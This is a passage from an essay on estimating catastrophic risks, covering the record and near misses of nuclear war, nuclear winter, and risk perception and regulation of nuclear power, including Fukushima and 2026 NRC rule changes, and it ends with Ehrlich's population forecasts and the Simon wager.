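A yearly risk of 3.7% would mean about a 98% chance of another nuclear attack within a century. A yearly risk of 1%, well within the limit, would mean the 63% chance already calculated, and the chance of no further attack in the past 81 years would have been 44%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been 92%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower rate, although the two rates imply very different risks for the future. Someone who began by thinking 1% much more likely than 0.1% should still think so.

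Getting a single estimate from the record requires an assumption about how plausible each level of yearly risk was in 1945. If every level from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, the chance of nuclear use is now 1 in 83, or 1.2%, for the next year and 55% for the next century. But hardly anyone would have thought a yearly risk of 90% as plausible as one of 1%, and a more reasonable assumption would give a lower estimate.

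The assumption that years are independent is also doubtful, because much of the danger comes in crises. If Kennedy's guess was right, and there was one other crisis as dangerous as Cuba, the chance of surviving both was 44%. That is the same as the chance of surviving 81 years at 1% a year, so the record is equally consistent with a steady danger and with one concentrated in two crises. If the danger is concentrated, preventing crises does more good than slightly reducing the risk in ordinary years, and Bunn calls preventing them the key step.

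At least the record is not badly distorted by survivorship. A limited nuclear attack would have left plenty of people to record it.

### Near misses

The absence of nuclear attacks doesn't show how often one nearly happened. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) describes two American false alarms. On 5 October 1960, the warning system reported a nuclear attack with 99.9% certainty because a radar in Greenland had picked up echoes from the Moon. On 9 November 1979, an operator mistakenly loaded a tape that simulated an attack. Between 1977 and 1984, there were 1,152 false alarms.

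*Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) argues that there might already have been a global nuclear war without people like the Soviet officers Vasilii Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov. In October 1962, Arkhipov refused to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo from a submarine that American ships were trying to force to the surface. In September 1983, Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false.

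One can reasonably argue that these incidents show a robust system. More than a thousand false alarms led to no launches. For a false warning to cause a launch, the officers on duty and their commanders would have to believe it, and a political leader would then have to believe that an enemy had chosen to start a nuclear war. Petrov did not control any missiles, and if he had passed on the warning, his superiors might still have doubted it. Organisations also learn from their mistakes. Participants in the survey by Williams and colleagues who thought the risk low often mentioned improvements in safety mechanisms.

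The 1,152 false alarms that passed without a launch don't rule out a high annual risk of one. By the rule of three, they put the risk from each alarm below about 0.26%. But there were about 144 alarms a year, so a risk of 0.26% each would still have meant a 31% risk of a launch every year. The 81-year record gives a much tighter limit on the annual risk.

Most alarms were also stopped early, so they tested only the first few safeguards. The case for luck concerns the last safeguard, a person who has to decide whether to use a weapon or report an attack, and it has seldom been tested. If it has held three times out of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 63% by the same statistical standard. Nobody had put Arkhipov on that submarine as a safety measure.

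Neither side can settle the matter, because nobody can repeat the 1983 incident with a different officer on duty. Near misses also become famous when the outcome seems to have depended on one person, so the well-known cases may exaggerate the role of luck. They are still good evidence against estimates of the risk that are close to zero, because they show that warning systems fail in ways their designers did not foresee and that people have come close to using nuclear weapons when no government had decided to start a nuclear war.

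### What experts expect

The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The superforecasters gave 1%, and a sample of the American public gave 10%. Spread evenly over about 20 years, the experts' figure is roughly 0.25% a year and the superforecasters' 0.05%. The historical record is little help in choosing between these rates, because 81 years without nuclear deaths on that scale had an 82% chance at the higher rate and a 96% chance at the lower one.

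Older surveys produced higher estimates, partly because they covered smaller events. In a 2005 survey, 79 security experts gave a median estimate of a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year. No attack occurred, but that is only weak evidence against their estimate, which implied an 80% chance of no attack.

Estimates diverge even more during a crisis. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a 2023 paper on AI forecasting, collected predictions from autumn 2022, when many people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The forecasting group Samotsvety estimated a 1.6% chance that a nuclear war would spread beyond Ukraine within a year. The physicist Max Tegmark put the risk of an imminent global nuclear war at 17%. According to Bunn, American agencies thought there was a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive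 threatened Crimea.

The experts surveyed in 2024 were mostly volunteers from the United States, Western Europe and South Asia, with very few from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Their figures are best read as a summary of informed opinion, not a measure of how often nuclear wars happen.

### Would a nuclear war be existential?

A war that kills 10 million people is a global catastrophe, but it is far from extinction. Whether a larger war could end humanity depends mostly on nuclear winter. In 2021 the US Congress asked for a new review of the evidence, which the National Academies published in 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*.

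The committee traced the steps from explosions to fires, smoke, climate, crops and finally society. Much of the outcome depends on how high the smoke rises. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay for years. Whether it gets that high depends on how much material in a modern city would burn, whether separate fires would merge into firestorms, and what the smoke would contain, none of which is well understood. The uncertainty grows with every step, though scientists understand the climate better than they understand the fires that would disturb it or how people would respond to hunger.

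The early studies assumed much larger wars than today's arsenals would allow, some with tens of thousands of powerful warheads. Smaller arsenals make the worst outcomes predicted in the 1980s less likely but do not rule them out. The National Academies committee proposed scenarios with 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, plus a single explosion, and assumed that countries would use only half their stockpiles. It did no modelling of its own and gave no estimate of deaths, and its instructions left out fallout.

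Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* says that, at the report's launch, the committee asked researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. This is sensible advice for emergency planners, but assessing whether nuclear war is an existential risk requires studying the extreme cases, because only they could end humanity.

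Even a terrible nuclear winter might leave many survivors. An opinion article in Common Dreams cites recent research suggesting that a nuclear winter could kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. If seven billion of the world's eight billion people died, a billion would remain, about as many as were alive in 1800. For humanity to die out, famine would have to reach the Southern Hemisphere, remote islands and anywhere else people could still grow or catch food. A permanent collapse of civilisation is easier to imagine, but nobody has shown that recovery would be impossible. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in a thousand over the next century, far below most estimates of the chance of a large nuclear war.

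On present evidence, nuclear war is certainly a global catastrophic risk, with a small, poorly understood chance of being existential. How much that chance should count depends on the question Parfit raised. Benton (2026) reports in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* that in October 2026 a Lancet Commission of 37 experts ranked nuclear war and the malicious use of AI highest among 17 threats to health. The commission compared the threats by how many years of healthy life people could lose to them up to 2100, so its measure leaves out everyone who might have lived after that.

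The case for reducing the danger does not depend on the answer. A 5% chance of at least 10 million deaths by 2045 means at least 500,000 expected deaths, and the superforecasters' 1% means at least 100,000. If the six measures would halve the 5% risk, as the median expert believed, adopting them would prevent at least 250,000 expected deaths among people already alive or soon to be born.

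## Nuclear power: public dread and official limits on risk

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and release radioactivity over a wide area. Such an accident could ruin a region but not end humanity. Nuclear power matters here because regulators and their critics have argued for decades about how small the chance of a disaster has to be, and other industries have borrowed the methods they developed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) mentions two recent attempts to adapt these methods to frontier AI.

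By the late 1960s American utilities were ordering dozens of reactors, and engineers wanted a general answer to "How safe is safe enough?" A research field developed around this question. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, opens its account of the field with the same question.

### Reading acceptable risk from behaviour

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed in *Science* to infer how much risk is acceptable from what people already did. He assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities through long trial and error, so an analyst could measure that balance and apply it to a new technology.

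According to Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"*, Starr measured risk as deaths per person per hour of exposure, and benefit as the average yearly benefit in dollars to each person involved. He valued skiing by what skiers spent on it, and activities people did not choose by what those activities contributed to their income. At similar levels of benefit, the public seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Starr also thought that acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit would justify about eight times the risk.

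He then applied the method to reactors. He put the deaths connected with conventional electricity at four a year for each million-kilowatt power station, and used this figure as a standard for nuclear plants.

People may put up with a risk without having accepted it. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that air pollution from European coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity. At that rate, a million-kilowatt coal station running most of the year would cause nearly 200 deaths, more than forty times Starr's figure. If that is roughly right, people living near coal stations had not agreed to the risk, because nobody had told them how large it was.

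The factor of 1,000 is also hard to interpret. Activities that people choose, such as skiing, tend to kill one person at a time and to leave participants some control. Starr's comparison therefore cannot show whether people tolerate more risk because they chose the activity, because they have some control, or because fewer people die at once.

### How psychologists measured dread

In a 1978 survey, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked people directly about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. The participants were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. In *What makes risk acceptable*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) describe the procedure and report how they repeated it with 75 Americans in 2013.

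Some participants rated each activity's benefit to society and others rated its risk of death. Everyone then said whether the present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be. Finally, they rated each activity on nine seven-point scales, including how voluntary the risk was, how well science understood it, whether it killed people singly or in large numbers, and whether people could think about it calmly or felt "great dread".

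In 1978, people judged that an activity should be safer in half of cases, and that it could be riskier in only 10%. This counts against Starr's assumption that society had already found a satisfactory balance.

Many of the nine ratings were correlated, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces overlapping scales with a few combined ones. Two factors explained most of the pattern. An activity scored high on *dread* if people felt it was catastrophic, likely to be fatal, and instinctively frightening. It scored high on *unknown risk* if it was new and involuntary, its effects were delayed, and neither scientists nor the people exposed understood it well. In later studies, dread also included lack of control and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits.

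In 1987 Slovic published a map of 81 hazards placed by these two factors. Nuclear reactor accidents were near the extreme of dread and high on unfamiliarity. He reported that League members and students had ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 activities, while a group of experts had ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. The public's did not, and mistaken estimates of deaths don't fully explain the difference. In an earlier survey, lay participants gave nuclear power the lowest death toll of any activity in an average year and still called it the riskiest. They expected far more deaths in a disastrous year.

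Nuclear power had much the same profile in 2013.

| Scale from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Average of all 30 | Position of nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary (7 = involuntary) | 5.08 | 2.85 | most involuntary |
| Control (1 = uncontrollable) | 2.19 | 4.32 | least controllable |
| Catastrophic (7 = kills many at once) | 5.97 | 3.19 | second to commercial aviation |
| Dread (7 = great dread) | 5.28 | 2.84 | most dreaded |
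| Severity (7 = certain to be fatal) | 5.71 | 4.16 | most likely to be fatal |
| Newness (1 = new) | 3.73 | 5.33 | newest |
| Known to science (7 = not known) | 2.47 | 2.40 | about average |

By then, participants thought science understood nuclear power about as well as it understood the other activities, so unfamiliarity can no longer explain much of the fear.

High dread did not mean that people demanded the greatest improvement in safety. Participants wanted nuclear power to be about two and a half times safer, and motor vehicles five to eight times safer. Oddly, they also wanted skiing to be at least seven times safer but were content with the present risk from handguns, which they had rated the riskiest technology of all. In 1978 people had wanted larger reductions for activities they thought riskier, but Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant relationship between perceived risk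 and the reduction people wanted. Ratings of dread have been much more stable than judgements of acceptable risk.

### Whether dread is a bias

Those who call dread a bias argue that money spent on dreaded risks could save more lives elsewhere. In 1990 the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi called the system for managing risks to life deeply flawed. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993) takes up their charge in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk* and asks whether officials overreact to rare but conspicuous dangers such as nuclear accidents, and do too little about cars, diet and smoking. Most early deaths do not occur in collective disasters. If the money that saves one life at a reactor would save ten on the roads, spending it on the reactor means nine more deaths.

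Slovic defended the public, arguing that ordinary people have a richer idea of risk than experts do and that it reflects legitimate concerns. Someone who lives beside a reactor may know exactly how many deaths to expect and still object that she never agreed to it, or that the electricity goes to a distant city. Slovic also argued that an accident can be a signal of further danger. People learn little when a well-understood machine kills someone, but even a minor reactor accident may mean that the experts have misjudged the whole technology.

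The surveys cannot settle this dispute because they show which ratings are correlated, not which ones cause the others. People may dread nuclear power because they think it could kill thousands, but dread may also lead them to think so. Examining the components separately is more useful. Lack of consent is a real feature of living near a reactor. Claims about catastrophic potential are partly factual, and engineers can test that part. A gut reaction adds no information about the danger, though the distress it causes is real.

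Some of these concerns also conflict, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980. Suppose one policy is certain to kill one particular person out of two, and another gives each of them an independent 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one under both policies. The second is fairer, but anyone who chooses it has to accept a 25% chance that both people die, which the first policy rules out. Respecting the values behind dread therefore still requires deciding which of them matters most.

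### The Reactor Safety Study

While psychologists studied the public's fear of nuclear power, the American government asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead an attempt to calculate the danger. The newly created Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the results in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor, which calculates how likely each chain of failures is and how much harm it would do.

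The team began with a possible fault and asked, at each step, whether the next safety system would work. For example, if a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that sequence melts the core once in 100,000 years. They found each safety system's failure rate by working backwards to the pumps, valves and human actions it depended on. They then added up the risks from all the sequences to get the total risk.

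The team estimated that a core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). They expected most melts to harm few people, because a strong containment building would hold back the radioactivity. The summary put the chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident with at least 1,000 early deaths at one in a million a year, and famously compared this to the chance of a meteorite killing that many people, which was about the same.

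The NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group praised the study's method but concluded that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. They could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. They also thought the summary misrepresented the study. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Very little radioactivity escaped. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator errors as major sources of risk, so it had found the right weaknesses even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable. A reader who saw only the comparison with meteorites would not have learned about those weaknesses.

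### Official limits

In 1986 the NRC set safety goals for American reactors. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the chance of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the chance of dying in all other accidents, or about 5 in 10 million a year. For people within ten miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer, or about 2 in a million a year. NRC staff also use a benchmark of one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. The goals guide the regulator, but an operator does not break the law by missing one.

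The British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published its limits on risk in 1988, after a long public inquiry into a new reactor at Sizewell. The limits divided risks into three bands. A risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for a worker, was intolerable except in extraordinary circumstances. A risk below about 1 in a million a year was broadly acceptable. The third band covered the risks in between. The upper limit for the public was close to the average risk of dying on British roads at the time.

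Between these levels, the operator had to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The idea comes from British safety law. In a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could omit a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

Suppose a filter would cut the yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. Over 40 years it would prevent 0.4 expected deaths. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £800,000. A filter costing £3 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the regulator counts a cost as grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds ten times the benefit, the operator would have to fit the filter, because the limit would be £8 million.

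ALARP therefore makes it harder to dismiss a precaution because of its cost. The outcome depends on the value assigned to preventing a death and on how large a disproportion counts as "gross", and reasonable people disagree about both.

### Limits for accidents that kill many people

The American goals and British bands limit the risk to an individual. So two identical plants could both meet them, one beside a village and one beside a city, although an accident near the city might kill a thousand times more people.

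Regulators can judge a plant's risk with a curve of accident frequency against number of deaths, usually called an F–N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people. A plant fails if its curve goes above a limit line on the graph.

In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive suggested one point on such a line, treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Multiplying the number of deaths by the yearly frequency gives 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01. If the line keeps this product constant, an accident that kills 500 or more people must be ten times rarer, happening at most once in 50,000 years.

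A steeper line reflects extra aversion to catastrophe. The Dutch guideline for hazardous industrial sites allowed an accident with 10 deaths once in 100,000 years and one with 100 deaths once in 10 million years, so an accident with ten times the deaths had to be a hundred times rarer. For 100 deaths, the British line above would permit one accident in 10,000 years, which is 1,000 times as often as the Dutch guideline. This is partly because the British line marks where risk becomes intolerable, while the Dutch line was a target, but the slopes also reflect different judgements about large accidents.

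A government can use an F–N curve to write its dread of large accidents into a rule that everyone can inspect. Extending the line to an accident that kills everyone raises further problems, which came up in the debate over particle colliders. The curve also includes only deaths, usually those caused directly by the accident, but most of the harm from Fukushima, the worst nuclear accident of this century, came about in other ways.

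### What the Fukushima accident did

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. More than 150,000 people left their homes, some on government orders and some by choice.

Nobody died of acute radiation sickness in the Fukushima accident. The Japanese government has attributed one later death to radiation, that of a worker who had lung cancer. The United Nations committee on the effects of atomic radiation does not expect any increase in cancer among residents to be large enough to detect.

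The evacuation did far more harm. More than 50 patients died while hospitals and nursing homes were being hurriedly evacuated, or soon afterwards. In Fukushima Prefecture, authorities have recognised over 2,300 deaths from indirect causes such as exhaustion, interrupted medical care and suicide. The tsunami also drove people from their homes, so the nuclear accident did not cause all of these deaths. But neighbouring Miyagi, where the tsunami killed several times as many people, recognised just over 900 indirect deaths. The difference suggests that the nuclear evacuation caused most of those in Fukushima.

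In 2017 Waddington, Thomas and colleagues weighed the cost of moving people against the life expectancy they would have lost by staying, and concluded that the radiation did not justify the long-term relocation. They were judging with hindsight. In the first days nobody knew how much radioactivity would escape, and the wind carried most of it out to sea. But officials could have known that moving frail patients without medical support would kill some of them.

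Fear of nuclear power also affected people far from the plant. Japan gradually shut down its other reactors and burned more imported fossil fuel, which raised the price of electricity. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that people therefore used less heating, and that the cold caused about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the cities they studied. Germany closed eight reactors within months, and coal replaced much of the lost power. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated that the German phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution. Germany already had plans to give up nuclear power before Fukushima, so this estimate covers the effects of the whole policy, not only the reaction to the accident. Both estimates depend on models of what would otherwise have happened.

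These figures are strong evidence against using dread as a guide to policy, but the accident was still serious. An evacuation is a foreseeable result of a meltdown, so a fair assessment should count its deaths among those caused by nuclear power. The world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so 2,300 deaths add about 0.02 per terawatt-hour, far below the estimate of 25 for coal. That comparison leaves out the loss of homes and farms and the breakup of communities, which were among the harms people had in mind when they rated nuclear power as catastrophic.

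### How often reactor cores melt

Commercial power reactors have melted down more often than the *Reactor Safety Study* estimated, which is evidence against the calm view of nuclear power. The study estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Accidents have destroyed five cores, one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. Over the roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, that is one accident in about 6,700 reactor-years, or one melted core in about 4,000. Including smaller and experimental reactors would make the rate higher.

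With so few accidents, chance could explain part of the difference. If the true rate were one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8%. The study also covered two American designs, and Chernobyl's reactor was very different from both. The record is much stronger evidence against the lower accident rates some designers have claimed. At one accident in 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 900.

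Even at the NRC's benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the world's 440 or so reactors would have one every 23 years on average, with a 36% chance of at least one in any decade. Actual experience has been close to this. People who concluded from "one in 10,000 years" that an accident would not happen in their lifetime had not multiplied the risk by the number of reactors.

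Fukushima also exposed a weakness in the method, which Lewis's group had already criticised in 1978. Suppose a plant has two backup generators, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But if one power cut in 1,000 comes with a flood that disables both generators, the chance that both fail is about 11 in 10,000. An analyst who leaves out the flood will get a precise figure that is too low by a factor of about 11.

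At Fukushima the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators together. In 2008 the plant owner's staff had calculated that a tsunami might reach more than 15 metres at the site, although the plant's defences were designed for less than 6. The company asked for further study and did not build a higher wall.

### American rules since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. Order 14300 called two parts of radiation protection "flawed", according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). One was the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely safe. The other was the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), an American rule similar to ALARP that dates from the 1970s.

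On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA. The change would come in early 2027 at the earliest, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that the Energy Department had already stopped using the principle. The NRC would keep its main annual dose limits of 5 rem for a worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public, and require stricter precautions as a worker's dose approaches the limit. But it would also raise the limits on doses from radioactive discharges, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026).

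The NRC kept the linear model of radiation risk. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains that the agency considered a fixed threshold below which it would treat radiation as safe, but rejected the idea because the science did not support one.

Supporters of the proposal have a reasonable complaint about ALARA, which Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said leaves designers of new reactors unable to tell how much shielding will be enough. He compared it to a road with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and a second rule telling drivers to go as slowly as they reasonably can. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told Texas Public Radio that the principle was a fair idea but had forced companies to adopt ever stricter measures in practice. The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026)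 quotes a critic of the change, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who said it would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save the industry money.

By a standard estimate, 100 rem adds about 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. On the linear model, someone who received the full public limit of 0.1 rem would therefore run a risk of about 1 in 20,000 for each year of exposure. That is fifty times the level that British regulators call broadly acceptable, and in the band where they require further reductions. A worker who received the full occupational limit of 5 rem would run a risk of about 1 in 400, above the British limit of 1 in 1,000. Most people receive far less than either limit, partly because of ALARA.

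The NRC (2026) argues that ALARA can add cost "without a measurable safety benefit". But a small benefit would be impossible to measure even if it were real. If 100,000 people each received 0.1 rem, the linear model predicts five extra cancer deaths. No study could detect those five deaths, because about 40,000 of the people would develop cancer anyway, but a regulator that accepts the model still has to count them.

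The NRC could instead have removed the ambiguity by setting a level at which the duty to reduce doses ends. British operators know roughly where the broadly acceptable band begins, and some American experts have proposed a similar level, called "below regulatory concern". That would address Nieh's complaint about an open-ended duty while keeping the duty in force for doses between that level and the limit.

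The NRC is also changing how it judges reactors. In March 2026 it approved an optional route to a licence, known as Part 53, which makes probabilistic risk assessment central to safety decisions. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that applicants also propose their own risk measures and targets. A second proposal from July would rewrite much of the remaining licensing system and might eventually allow reactors to run for 100 years. In October the NRC agreed to let applicants reuse safety data from Energy and Defense Department projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency says it will still review each design independently. It also quotes commissioner Bradley Crowell, who told Congress in May that the NRC had been losing its most experienced staff.

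Licensing decisions will rely more on calculations like Rasmussen's, while outsiders will have fewer opportunities to check them. New rules published on 3 November set strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents can contest a licence, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Two weeks later the NRC published a rule that would limit its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would also stop its regular reviews of the agency's safety research, and would lose its power to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The NRC estimates that the rule would save less than $400,000 a year. It is due to take effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections.

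## Two forecasts of exponential growth: world population in 1968 and COVID-19 in 2020

In 1968 the American biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, a best-selling book warning that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The famines he expected did not happen. In early 2020 several distinguished scholars warned the public against overreacting to a new coronavirus, which went on to kill millions. Both the population and the number of infections were doubling at regular intervals, so both forecasts depended on what would slow the growth and how soon.

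### Growth with and without a limit

A quantity grows exponentially when the amount added in each period is proportional to the amount already there:

N(t) = N₀ × e^(rt)

N₀ is the starting amount, r is the growth rate and t is the time. The doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the growth rate in per cent. In 1968 the world had about 3.5 billion people and its population was growing by about 2% a year, a rate that doubles it in 35 years. In mid-March 2020, American deaths from COVID-19 were doubling about every three days.

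Nothing grows like this forever. The simplest formula for growth with a limit, K, is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K ÷ (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × e^(−rt))

The growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − N/K). It starts close to r and falls toward zero as N approaches the limit, K. Suppose 1,000 people have caught a disease and that number doubles every three days at first.

| Day | No limit | Limit of 10 million | Limit of 1 million |
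|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 32,000 | 31,900 | 31,000 |
| 21 | 128,000 | 126,400 | 113,600 |
| 30 | 1,024,000 | 929,000 | 506,000 |
| 42 | 16,384,000 | 6,210,000 | 943,000 |

On day 15 the three columns differ by about 3%, and nobody can count cases in a new epidemic that precisely. By day 30 the lower limit is obvious, but half of the million people have already caught the disease. A forecaster can learn the growth rate from early figures but almost nothing about the limit, which has to be worked out from knowledge of the process.

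Ehrlich knew that population growth had to stop eventually. He calculated that steady doubling would produce 60 million billion people in about 900 years, or 100 for every square yard of the Earth's surface. Growth might stop because parents chose to have fewer children or because the death rate rose. Farmers could also raise the limit by growing more food. An epidemic slows when people become immune, keep away from each other or obey restrictions. If each case infects 2.5 others at first, immunity alone stops the growth once 60% of people are immune.

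These feedbacks need time to work. If a population takes 35 years to double, a generation can change its habits in that time. But when infections double every three days and death comes about three weeks after infection, infections can multiply 128-fold before anyone sees the deaths that today's infections will cause.

### The famines that did not come

Ehrlich wrote that the battle to feed humanity was already lost and that no emergency programme could prevent mass starvation in the 1970s. He doubted that India would ever feed itself. He also endorsed a triage proposal under which the United States would stop sending food to countries it judged beyond saving. The proposal's supporters included India among those countries.

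Population grew much as he expected. It reached 7 billion in 2011, doubling in 43 years instead of 35. But food production grew faster. Farmers worldwide harvested about 1.6 tonnes of cereals per hectare in 1968 and now harvest more than 4. New wheat varieties, together with fertiliser and irrigation, raised India's wheat harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. The average number of children per woman also fell, from about five to just over two. If the population had kept growing by 2% a year, the world would now have more than 11 billion people instead of about 8.3 billion.

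Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s, perhaps one or two per cent of the number Ehrlich predicted. Even those deaths do not fit his theory well. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, when it suffered a severe famine, than in the years just before and after. Many people starved because floods had put them out of work and they could not afford rice.

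Ehrlich's main mistake was to treat the food supply as a nearly fixed limit that humanity was about to reach. His defenders reply that farmers raised the limit by draining groundwater and using large amounts of fertiliser, and cannot do so indefinitely. Norman Borlaug, who bred the new wheat varieties, said in 1970 that they had delayed the problem by only a few decades. This is a reasonable argument about the future, but Ehrlich's prediction about the 1970s was still wrong.

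### Coercion in India

Belief in an emergency made harsh measures easier to defend. When an Indian minister proposed compulsory sterilisation for fathers of three or more children, Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have supported the plan and supplied vehicles and surgical instruments. He admitted that this might be coercion, but called it "coercion in a good cause".

In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in India. Her government then gave officials sterilisation quotas to meet. Officials withheld wages, ration cards or licences from people who refused to be sterilised, and in some places the police rounded men up. Doctors sterilised about 8 million people in the year to March 1977, three times as many as in the year before. An official inquiry later recorded more than 1,700 deaths connected with the operations.

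Ehrlich did not cause the sterilisation campaign. India had run a family planning programme since 1952, its own politicians drove the campaign, and foreign lenders and aid agencies had pressed for faster results. But the false forecast that hundreds of millions would otherwise starve made forced surgery look like the lesser evil. The campaign also set back family planning. Voters voted Gandhi out in March 1977, and sterilisations fell to about a million the next year. Indian women now have about two children each, and the state of Kerala reached that level early through education and health care, without comparable force.

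### The wager and the luck defence

The economist Julian Simon thought that people respond to scarcity by finding new supplies and substitutes, so that resources become cheaper in the long run. In 1980 he offered to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the total price, adjusted for inflation, had risen after ten years, and they would pay him if it had fallen. By 1990 the world had about 800 million more people and all five metals were cheaper in real terms. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

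Ehrlich's supporters say Simon was lucky, and they have evidence. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) examines other ten-year periods since 1900 and finds that Ehrlich would have won in most of them. Metal prices were high in 1980, a recession followed, and an international cartel that had been propping up the price of tin collapsed in 1985.

So the bet does not prove Simon's theory, but his luck is not evidence for Ehrlich's either. Metal prices are a poor measure of whether people can eat. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later proposed a bet on 15 environmental trends, such as temperature and the area of tropical forest. Simon refused because his claims were about human welfare, which most of these trends did not measure. The famine forecast can be checked directly against famine deaths, which were about a hundredth of the number predicted, and luck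 in metal markets cannot explain that difference.

Another defence is that the warnings worked, because governments and scientists acted on them. *The Population Bomb* came too late to deserve much of the credit. India had imported 18,000 tonnes of the new wheat seed in 1966, and world population growth was already near its peak when the book appeared. Earlier warnings are more likely to have helped, since fear of hunger helped persuade American foundations to pay for crop research from the 1940s and for family planning in the 1950s. But Ehrlich thought that research could not succeed in time. If warnings did prevent the famines, he was wrong to say that nothing could prevent them.

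### Alarm and calm over COVID-19

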